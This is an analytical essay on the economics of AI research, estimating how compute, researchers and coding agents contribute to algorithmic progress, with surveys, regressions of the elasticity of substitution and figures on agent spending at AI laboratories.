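The method has several weaknesses. The compute figures cover only final training runs, so the data would understate the effect of compute if the ratio of trial runs to final runs varied between projects. Authors who use a lot of compute are more likely to report it, which probably makes the effect look larger. Well-known teams may also get more compute because they are good, and the measure of human capital may not fully account for this. Both tests had plenty of labelled images, so extra compute may have helped more than it would in fields where data are scarce.

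Even so, the estimates are close to what laboratories were spending at the time. OpenAI's cloud bill was about a quarter of its costs in 2017, and non-staff costs were at most 30 percent of DeepMind's total in 2018. This partly supports reading spending shares as weights. But the compute share has since risen to 50 percent or more, whereas it would have stayed the same in a production function with fixed weights. With Besiroglu and colleagues' weights, compute would account for 52 to 67 percent of the growth in effort in the earlier example, rather than 72 to 89 percent.

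### Whether researchers want more chips or more colleagues

Researchers who answered a 2022 survey by CSET put talent well ahead of compute. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey drew on a pool of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or held technical AI jobs in industry, and it received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of those who completed it, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

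| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it very or extremely important to your most significant project? | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| What would you spend money on first if your project's budget doubled? | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

The question about a doubled budget is more useful here because it concerns the effect of additional spending. An input can be essential to a project even if more of it would add little.

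The same respondents rated five possible causes of the previous decade's progress, including compute, better algorithms and more researchers. Compute ranked highest, with 59 percent strongly agreeing that it had driven progress, compared with 32 percent for more researchers. This fits the growth formula, in which compute can account for most of the growth even while individual projects are short of people. For the following decade, 40 percent strongly agreed that compute would drive progress, while 53 percent said the same of better algorithms.

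Staff at a frontier laboratory might answer differently. In the survey, 82 percent of academics used machines that their university had already paid for, compared with 52 percent of industry researchers. Someone with free computing time naturally spends extra money on people. Academics can also choose topics that suit the machines they have, and one respondent described deliberately picking projects that a lack of compute or data would not block. A laboratory competing to build the most capable model has less freedom to avoid expensive research.

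However, a survey by Gelles and colleagues found few differences between academia and industry. Both groups reported similar numbers of chip-hours for their most compute-intensive projects and similar concern about future access. Concern depended more on how much compute respondents used than on where they worked, and the heaviest users worried most about not having enough. The survey's heaviest-use category started at about 50,000 chip-hours, while Olmo 3 took 8.34 million. The survey therefore provides little evidence about work on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and it predates ChatGPT.

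Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking laboratory managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If s were 0.75, the weights were fixed and λ were 1, the answers would be about 1.2, 1.7 and 2. The third answer would also give an estimate of λ, since an answer below 2 would suggest diminishing returns.

### How fast algorithms improve

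Estimating the return to research also requires a figure for the speed of algorithmic progress. A 2024 study of language model pretraining by Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance fell almost threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and others of 3.5-fold a year, which includes later stages of training.

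*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the figure for pretraining with two other estimates of how fast efficiency is rising. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, and another study derived a threefold rate from the falling prices of open models. These figures are close, but Epoch AI's own best guess is tenfold, and it warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

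The table shows what different rates imply for the return to research if compute grows 4-fold and staff 1.7-fold. The two lowest rates come from research by Gundlach and colleagues, and the lower of the two is the figure given in a summary by Cunningham and colleagues. The rates cover different years and stages of training, so the results only illustrate how sensitive the return is to the rate.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Return if s = 0.75 | Return if s = 0.5 |
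|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, average for 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Whitfill and others | 3.5-fold | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 1.96 | 2.40 |

Changing s from 0.75 to 0.5 raises the return by about a fifth, while choosing a different estimate of algorithmic progress can change it more than fivefold. Better measurements of algorithmic progress would therefore improve this calculation much more than better financial accounts from the laboratories.

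### How much of the improvement depends on scale

To find out which inventions made language models more efficient, Gundlach and colleagues replaced newer components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold because their benefits overlapped. Even with generous estimates for better data and other changes they could not test, the total at small scale was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

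Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing training compute between model size and the amount of data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of it when measured in logarithms. Those two changes still made up most of the gain when the team varied the measured difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers by 25 percent in either direction.

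Part of the gain cannot be credited to either methods or chips alone, because new methods save more compute in larger training runs. For example, a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using the methods of 2023 has 1.3 million times as much compute as a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP using those of 2012. The newer methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 20 at the smaller size and about 3,360 at the larger.

A developer could go from a small model built with old methods to a large one built with new methods by scaling up and switching methods in either order. If it scaled up first, compute would account for 63 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms. If it switched methods first, compute would account for 87 percent. Both routes end with the same model, so the difference of 23 percentage points is due to compute and new methods jointly.

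The other 13 to 37 percent of the gain came from new methods, but finding them took compute for experiments as well as people. If compute was responsible for 72 to 89 percent of the growth in research effort, as in the earlier example, growth in research staff accounts for only about 1.5 to 10 percent of the total gain. This is a rough estimate at best because it combines figures from different years. It also measures only the effect of hiring more people, not the value of existing staff, which can be large even for a small team like the one that developed the Transformer.

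Growth in scale can also look like algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises 63 percent each year, but they stay exactly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. A laboratory that discovered nothing and only bought more chips could therefore appear to make rapid algorithmic progress. If its compute stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too, even if its researchers were as productive as before.

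Better data may explain another large part of the gains. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2 with those in training data between 2019 and 2025. In 2019, a standard open dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, open datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the most useful text. Patel and Han found a much larger gain from data, but they call it naive to conclude that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was simply better data engineering.

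*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar argument, but points to signs that algorithms have begun to matter more, such as new network designs from DeepSeek and Google and a more efficient training method called Muon. It adds that even the recent success of reinforcement learning depended partly on data.

Filtering text takes both compute and researchers, so the formula already covers it. Data that a laboratory buys from outside suppliers needs its own weight. If the laboratory in the earlier example also spent $50 million on data, the weights would be 0.67 for compute, 0.22 for labour and 0.11 for data. Leaving purchased data out of the formula attributes its contribution to compute and researchers.

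### When spending shares are the wrong weights

The cost-share rule assumes that a laboratory can buy as many chips as it wants at the market price. When chips are scarce, a laboratory may be unable to get more even if it is willing to pay above that price. Suppose the laboratory that spends $300 million on compute and $100 million on pay would pay double the market price for extra chips. Valued at that price, its compute is worth $600 million, and compute's correct weight is 0.86 instead of 0.75. Something like this probably happened in 2026, when Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term compute than under its long contracts. Conversely, if a laboratory has committed to more chips than it turns out to need, its compute share overstates what another chip would add.

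Market power can also distort the weights. Whitfill and Wu note that the market for AI chips is not competitive, because Nvidia supplies so much of it. The rule can still hold with a dominant seller, since a laboratory that has to accept Nvidia's price can still divide its spending so that the last dollar adds as much progress whether it goes to chips or people. The rule fails when a buyer is so large that its own orders push up the price. If buying 10 percent more compute raises the price of all of a laboratory's compute by 5 percent, an extra chip-hour costs the laboratory 1.5 times the average price, and the weight of compute rises from 0.75 to 0.82. Similarly, if hiring one star researcher means giving everyone else a raise, the pay share understates the weight of labour.

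Laboratories may also pay researchers for reasons other than their research. A laboratory might offer a researcher millions of dollars in stock to stop her from taking its methods to a competitor. That spending adds nothing to research effort. If half of the $100 million in pay served this purpose, the weight of compute would be 300/350, or 0.86.

Laboratories also learn from each other, which affects the return to research more than the weights do. Besiroglu and colleagues assume that all researchers draw on a common stock of published knowledge, while Whitfill and Wu's formula gives each company its own. Suppose a laboratory increases its effort 3.2-fold and triples its efficiency, but half of that gain, in logarithms, comes from copying competitors. The return to its own research is then 0.47 instead of 0.94. Adding up effort and progress across the whole industry would avoid most of this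 problem, but Google, Meta and xAI do not publish the necessary figures.

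## Whether compute and researchers can replace each other

The growth formula gives compute the same weight however many chips a laboratory already has, which works for small changes. But a laboratory that got ten times as many chips but no extra staff might have nobody free to study the results, so one more chip would add much less than before. How far the weights shift depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other.

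Economists often model this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Whitfill and Wu use one to combine research compute, K, and researchers, L, into research effort, F:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The value of σ determines what happens when only one input grows.

- If σ is below 1, compute and researchers are complements. Adding only one of them helps less and less, and effort eventually hits a ceiling.
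- If σ equals 1, the function becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ), known as Cobb-Douglas. This is the case with fixed weights.
- If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

If compute's initial weight is 0.75 and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, a laboratory that hires more researchers without buying more chips can raise its research effort by at most a third. If σ is 1 or more, hiring alone can raise effort without limit.

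### What the spending ratio reveals

A laboratory that minimises its costs responds to prices, and the size of its response depends on σ. If r is the price of a unit of compute and w the cost of a researcher, it chooses:

K/L = [γ/(1 − γ)]^σ × (w/r)^σ

Multiplying both sides by r/w turns quantities into spending:

R = rK/(wL) = [γ/(1 − γ)]^σ × (w/r)^(σ − 1)

So when labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to compute, compute per researcher rises by σ percent and R changes by σ − 1 percent. The table shows what happens to a laboratory with R = 3 if the price of compute halves and pay stays the same.

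| σ | Compute per researcher | New R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2-fold | 3 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 6 |

When chips get cheaper, a laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on them if compute and researchers are complements, and a larger share if they are substitutes, because it then buys enough extra chips to outweigh the lower price. If the ratio of compute spending to researcher spending rises while compute gets cheaper, that therefore suggests they are substitutes, as long as nothing else has changed.

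OpenAI's accounts fit that pattern. Its ratio of compute spending to the pay of all staff rose at most threefold between 2017 and 2024, from about 0.33 to 1.0. If a dollar bought 30 percent more compute each year and average pay doubled over the period, labour became about 12.5 times as expensive relative to compute, which gives a σ of at most 1.4. If average pay instead rose tenfold because of stock, the upper limit is 1.3.

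### When technology changes as well as prices

The condition that nothing else changed is hard to meet, because AI research worked differently in 2024 than in 2017. New methods can make extra compute more useful. The Transformer did, because its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. A laboratory that adopted it would have wanted more chips per researcher even if chip prices had never fallen, which corresponds to a higher γ in the formula.

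Imagine that labour becomes four times as dear relative to compute and that R triples. Several explanations fit equally well.

| σ | Effect of prices on R | Effect of new methods on R | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3-fold rise | None | 3-fold rise |
| 1 | None | 3-fold rise | 3-fold rise |
| 0.5 | Halves | 6-fold rise | 3-fold rise |

An outsider sees only the last column. In 1978 the economists Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved, more generally, that an analyst cannot use a record of output, inputs and prices over time to separate σ from technical change that favours one input without assuming something about how that change happened. Anyone who estimates σ from the history of AI laboratories has to make such an assumption, usually that γ stayed constant.

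### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research. They collected yearly data through 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (from 2023). They report 27 firm-years, although the periods they list add up to only 25. They define "research compute" as the compute used for experiments, excluding the compute used to train released models.

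| Quantity | Where they got it | What they had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
| Pay | DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018; otherwise job postings, salary websites, visa data and news reports | Salary is always 40 percent of total pay |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of GPUs, per FLOP, from each laboratory's cloud provider | Which chips each laboratory used each year |
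| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by year | A year without a major model equals the year before |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The fraction never changes |

They then regressed compute per researcher on the relative price of labour, with a separate baseline for each laboratory. The slope, σ, was 2.58. This can be called the compute version because it measures compute in FLOP.

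They worried that FLOP might be the wrong unit. As models grow, a useful test of a new idea may have to grow too, so that a laboratory needs more compute just to run the same number of informative experiments. In what can be called the experiments version, they replaced K in the CES function with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, E:

E = x × K/T

Here T is training compute, and x reflects how well small experiments predict large ones. If a run a thousandth the size of the largest model is good enough, x is 1,000. This version adds training compute to the regression and gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

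Whitfill and Wu's standard errors, which allow for noise in the data, imply 95 percent ranges of about 1.3 to 3.9 for the compute version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the experiments version. The true uncertainty is larger, because the ranges were calculated as if each version's formula were correct, and with data from only four laboratories.

Their appendix repeats both regressions with different samples and methods.

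| Variation | Firm-years | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The results for the experiments version are qualitatively similar throughout. The compute version is less stable, although the paper describes its results the same way. In the sample from 2020 onwards, its estimate of σ is 1.49 with a standard error of about 0.65, so it is not clearly different from 1. With the other calculation of compute prices, σ drops just below 1, and the appendix doesn't explain the adjustment.

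The last row addresses the worry that something else, such as rising productivity, drove up both researchers' pay and their use of compute. Whitfill and Wu predicted each laboratory's pay from general wages for skilled workers nearby, reasoning that local wages have no direct effect on how AI research works. This helps with shocks specific to one laboratory but does little about technical change, because local wages and the usefulness of compute may both have risen over the decade.

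### Why the same data give opposite answers

A hypothetical example shows how the same facts can support both answers. A laboratory keeps 100 researchers at the same pay. The price of compute halves, and the laboratory's research compute and largest training run both grow to six times their original size. Its spending on research compute triples, so R triples.

In the compute version, the price of compute halved and the laboratory responded by using six times as much per researcher. Since 2^2.58 is about 6, σ is 2.58. In the experiments version, a full-size experiment now takes six times as much compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much. The laboratory still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as it did before the price tripled, so σ is 0.

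Both versions explain the same increase in R, which happened while compute was getting cheaper and experiments at the scale of the largest models were getting more expensive. The choice between the two versions depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments.

The evidence on whether compute and researchers can replace each other is mixed. Epoch AI notes that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few innovations that matter more at larger scale, which would make large experiments hard to avoid. But Barnett found that half of 36 pretraining innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which suggests that plenty of research can be done without increasing compute in step with the largest models.

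Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses historical evidence to argue against a strict compute limit. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently has not. This is evidence against σ = 0, but it is weaker than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues showed that larger training runs can make old inventions look like new progress, so a real slowdown in discovery could have gone unnoticed.

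A middle position is also possible. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but laboratories may be getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. If so, useful experiments would still grow with the largest models, but more slowly. Their price would have risen less than the experiments version assumes, and might even have fallen.

### How much depends on the missing data

Whitfill and Wu call research compute their coarsest variable. They assumed that every laboratory spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year, based on a report that OpenAI did so in 2024.

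The fraction is almost certainly too low, because Epoch AI's list covers only the training of actual models, and OpenAI's other research compute in 2024 cost about nine times as much as its final training runs. But an error by a constant factor would not change the slope of the line. If the true amount was always 27 times the assumed one, every value of ln(K/L) would rise by the same 3.3.

An error that changes over time does affect the slope, and typical growth rates show roughly how much. Cunningham and colleagues list headcount growth of two- to threefold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and training compute growth of four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The values of σ in the table come from solving each version's formula with the middle of each range and an assumed 30 percent annual improvement in the cost-effectiveness of compute.

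| Assumption | Growth of R per year | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute stays a fixed fraction of training compute; pay per person is flat | 38% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| The fraction rises 30% a year | 80% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| The fraction falls 25% a year | 4% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| The fraction is fixed; pay per person rises 30% a year | 7% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Both kinds of error are worth taking seriously. Experiments took a growing share of the Olmo 3 team's chip-hours from one family of models to the next. If something similar happened at the large laboratories, the fraction rose and the two versions differ even more than they appear to.

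Errors in pay work in the other direction. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40 percent of total pay, but OpenAI had no stock to give in 2016, and by 2024 salaries made up only about 14 percent of its total pay. Their figures based on advertised salaries therefore probably miss much of the increase in total pay. If so, labour became more expensive over time than the data show, and the same rise in compute per researcher implies a lower σ in the compute version.

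In each row, the less R grows, the closer σ is to 1 in both versions. If R does not change, both give 1, whatever the unit of compute. Company accounts show little clear growth in R since 2024, which, taken at face value, suggests a σ near 1 in both versions. But two years of rough figures are weak evidence. In a year when a dollar buys 30 percent more compute and pay is flat, an error of 10 percent in the growth of R changes σ in the compute version by almost 0.4.

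The experiments version has a further problem. Because research compute is a third of training compute by assumption, training compute appears on both sides of the regression. The number of large experiments per laboratory, E, then never changes in the data, and the only quantity left to respond to prices is headcount. In the model:

ln(L) = constant + σ × ln(r × T/w)

The term in brackets is the cost of a full-size training run relative to a researcher's pay. Headcount should grow by σ percent for each one percent rise in this relative cost. The regression explains 98 percent of the variation in compute per researcher, but much of that is because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

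Headcount grew and full-size runs became more expensive, which is why the first row of the table gives 0.7 rather than zero. Whitfill and Wu's regression gave −0.10 because it estimates the effects of prices and training compute separately. According to their formula, those effects should be σ and 1 − σ, which add up to 1. Their tables report only the effect of prices. An estimate that forced the two effects to add up to 1 would probably have been above zero.

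### Objections from readers

Whitfill and Wu first published the study as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they said they would choose the experiments version if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if the compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result, but it changed the result completely. In a footnote, they acknowledged that this reasoning was far from conclusive. In the paper, they keep the argument but add that the compute version has better data and that it is not obvious which version is correct.

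The argument is weak because the measure of research compute is built from training compute. Adding training compute to the regression would change the result even if the compute version were true, because any noise in training compute would appear on both sides.

One reader pointed out that the research compute figures were very small. The method implies that OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for research in 2023 and 2024, which would have cost around $30 million, yet the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The authors replied that the gap does not affect the estimate of σ as long as the missing factor is unrelated to relative prices. They agreed that it should make people less certain, since it shows how little outsiders know about what laboratories count as research and as training.

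Another reader argued that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If a laboratory needs half as much compute to train a model of a given quality, it can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality on the same chips. The authors agreed and said that their compute version had understated how fast compute was getting cheaper. They tried a correction in which efficiency doubles every eight months. With the growth rates used above, this lowers σ from 2.2 to about 1.25, because the same rise in R now goes with a much larger fall in price. The correction doesn't change the experiments version if laboratories always use better algorithms to train more capable models, since the experiments then have to improve as well.

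The most basic criticism was that laboratories may not minimise costs. One reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make it about 1.5 times as productive, while doubling its GPUs would make it 1.18 times as productive. Under fixed weights, a cost-minimising Anthropic would then spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on compute. The reader estimated the actual ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that.

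The authors answered that the best figures available, OpenAI's $700 million in salaries and $1 billion in research compute, give a ratio of 0.7 instead of 0.28, which would reduce the discrepancy to less than fourfold. But those figures leave out stock and most research compute. With the range of R estimated earlier for OpenAI in 2024, the discrepancy is between three- and sixfold, and it depends on one person's guess about productivity. The authors agreed that their cost formula may be wrong, because laboratories cannot hire and train people as quickly as they would like and large buyers of chips may get discounts.

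A constant discrepancy would again shift only the intercept. But if the discrepancy grew as laboratories expanded faster than they could hire, it would look like a preference for compute and make the estimate of σ too high in the compute version.

Whitfill and Wu also count every researcher as identical, so their estimates describe the effect of adding more researchers of the same kind. The estimates do not show how far cleverer or faster researchers could make up for missing chips.

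### Figures from manufacturing

Before there were estimates for AI, people arguing about compute bottlenecks used one from manufacturing. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in US manufacturing was 0.7. According to Forethought, Epoch AI used this figure as an example to argue that a shortage of compute would soon limit progress driven by software alone. Forethought also cites, second-hand, a range for economists' estimates in general that works out to about 0.45 to 0.87.

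These numbers imply a ceiling on research effort when compute is fixed. With σ = 0.7 and equal weights on compute and labour, unlimited labour would raise effort about fivefold. Forethought considers such low ceilings implausible because it thinks unlimited, highly intelligent researchers could make AI software improve at least ten times as fast by running smaller experiments, stopping failed ones early and improving every part of the process. It therefore puts σ for AI research between 0.83 and 1.

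That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. With σ = 0.83, the ceiling is about 32-fold if compute's weight is 0.5, but only about fourfold if it is 0.75, which is near the top of the range that OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending suggests. At the higher weight, a 32-fold gain would require a σ above 0.9.

Forethought gives other reasons to distrust the factory figure. Such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also mostly measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is why σ tends to be closer to 1 in the long run. AI researchers can also test ideas on small models, which has no equivalent in a factory.

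Most of these are reasons for uncertainty as much as for a higher number. Extrapolating by a factor of thousands could produce errors in either direction, and some experiments take a fixed time to run however many researchers there are. The manufacturing figure is mainly a reminder that complements are common, though it also falls just inside the 95 percent range for the experiments version.

Another estimate comes from within AI, though from computer vision rather than language models. Besiroglu and colleagues assumed a σ of 1 and report that their own estimates of substitution support this. Comparing projects from the same year partly avoids the problem of changing technology. But their data cover only the compute used in final training runs, and the projects were far smaller than any at OpenAI or Anthropic.

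### Asking researchers and running experiments

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the findings on substitution as "inconclusive" and offered no new estimate. They say nobody knows whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow, which is the point on which the two versions differ.

Other recent models choose a value instead of estimating one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes a σ between 0 and 1, but this σ describes substitution between different research tasks, not between compute and researchers. The paper also leaves compute for experiments out of its model. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing economies, tries values from 0.8 to 1.6 for substitution between AI and workers because it finds no direct estimates for Latin America.

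In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast if cognitive labour were abundant, and stressed how unsure they were. They thought abundant labour could get much more out of limited compute by designing experiments better and removing subtle bugs, but that progress would still have to wait for experiments to finish. If these guesses are read as ceilings on effort, they correspond to a σ of 0.5 to 0.8 with equal weights, or 0.7 to 0.9 if compute's weight is 0.75.

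Experiments could avoid the problems of historical data, because the experimenter decides how much compute each researcher gets. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to test how well methods that work in small runs carry over to large ones, and warn that a full test would need enough compute for a frontier training run. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and compute, or using AI agents in place of people, which would be cheaper. Their cheapest option is the survey of laboratory managers described earlier.

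That survey asks about doubling the inputs, which would reveal very little about σ. If compute's weight is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers would raise effort 1.14-fold with σ = 0.5, 1.19-fold with σ = 1 and 1.22-fold with σ = 2, and no manager can judge such small differences. Ten times as many researchers would raise effort 1.3-fold, 1.8-fold and 2.4-fold. Those figures are easier to tell apart, but a tenfold increase is further from anything a manager has seen.

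Several groups have varied the compute available to AI agents that do research, though not to measure σ. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research tasks, three times each, on H100s instead of slower A6000 chips. The agent's average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that poor experiment design, not compute, limited the agent. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents worked on language model pretraining and could normally make three full-size training runs. When they could instead spend the compute of two of those runs on experiments of any size, their results generally got worse.

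*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that, across 312 runs, the same agent with the same model tended to score higher when it used more of its compute budget (rank correlation 0.55). This doesn't show that the extra compute caused the better scores, since an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 experiments, by using methods that needed less compute. In this setting at least, the number of experiments was a poor guide to the amount of compute used.

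These results suggest that compute helps little when a researcher plans experiments badly. In that sense compute and skill are complements, but this doesn't show that compute and the number of researchers are. None of the experiments varied labour and compute independently, so none can be used to estimate σ. The agents also worked on small tasks, which don't raise the question of near-frontier experiments.

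Adding more years to Whitfill and Wu's data would not easily solve the problem either. They assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, which they considered very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Since then, coding agents have taken over part of the work, and spending on them counts as compute even though it pays for labour.

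## Compute bought to do researchers' work

OpenAI and Anthropic now use AI agents for part of their research. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor, to carry out a task in many steps. Agents write research code, launch training runs and monitor them for problems. The companies record the cost of agents as compute, although an agent that debugs a training script does the work of an engineer.

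### Dividing the budget in three

While only people did the thinking, a comparison of compute with pay was also a comparison of experiments with thinking. To keep the second comparison, an analyst now has to divide the research budget into three parts:

- experiment compute, which runs the trials;
- AI labour, which is inference that does work a researcher or engineer would otherwise do;
- human labour, which is researcher pay.

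This hypothetical example excludes final training runs, which remain a separate item. A laboratory starts with 700 for experiments and 300 for people, then spends 100 on agents.

| | Experiments | Agents | People | R in the accounts | Experiments / all labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 700 | 0 | 300 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Agents replace a third of the staff | 700 | 100 | 200 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
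| Agents join the existing staff | 700 | 100 | 300 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

If agents replace people, R rises from 2.3 to 4 although the mix of thinking and experiments stays the same. If the laboratory keeps all its staff, R rises even though the mix shifts towards thinking. Recent years look more like the last row, since OpenAI and Anthropic have kept hiring.

The same error can distort estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers become more expensive and the laboratory replaces some of them with agents, while keeping the ratio of experiments to thinking fixed. The accounts show more compute per researcher and a higher R, which suggests that σ is above 1. But the laboratory has only replaced one kind of labour with another, and σ between experiments and labour could still be zero.

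Spending on agents is sometimes hard to separate from spending on experiments, because both can consist of running a language model. Having a model attempt a million mathematics problems during reinforcement learning is part of an experiment, but having it write the code that scores the answers counts as labour. Using a model to sort training documents by quality could go in either category, so a laboratory publishing the three amounts would need to state how it classifies such work.

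### How much the laboratories use agents

The most detailed figures come from two OpenAI reports, both titled *Research acceleration* (2026). One is a September report on work inside the company, and the other was published in November. The table also includes July's median from Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування* and September's figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. All amounts are per researcher per day, at OpenAI's list prices for customers.

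| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| July | $162 | |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Use has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published by Epoch AI in October. The analysis used breakpoint fits, which let the growth rate change partway through the period. The later figures broadly agree. The median quadrupled between mid-August and October, although growth slowed to 62 percent in the last month, equivalent to doubling in about six weeks.

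Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, guesses that the sharp rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a more expensive model. Agents' running time has grown more slowly than the median bill. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. The figure later reached 5.7, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.

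Anthropic's listing documents include no separate amount for agents. The company counts internal use of Claude as research and development, according to Tom's Hardware, and R&D World puts its total research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. By the earlier estimate, staff use cost Anthropic little more than $20 million in April. Anthropic has not published the September figure, but if staff use doubled every month after April, as at OpenAI, it would have reached about $700 million in September, more than a fifth of the company's average monthly compute bill for that quarter.

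Anthropic has published an index of how much research Claude does, using Epoch AI's scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading corresponds to AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

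Anthropic calls the index a prototype. It based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made them, according to its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The 26 percent is not a share of spending or labour saved, because a person still supervises every task that Claude leads.

The same post shows that Anthropic can measure at least part of the data needed for a three-way division. For a sample week in July, it reported that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research. It must have measured the compute for AI-driven research separately to calculate the second percentage. It did not publish the amounts of compute.

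### Agent activity and research progress

Agents' output has grown much faster than measures closer to research progress, such as the amount of code shipped. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. By August the increase since December was 124-fold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Code shipped per contributor had risen only several-fold since before 2025.

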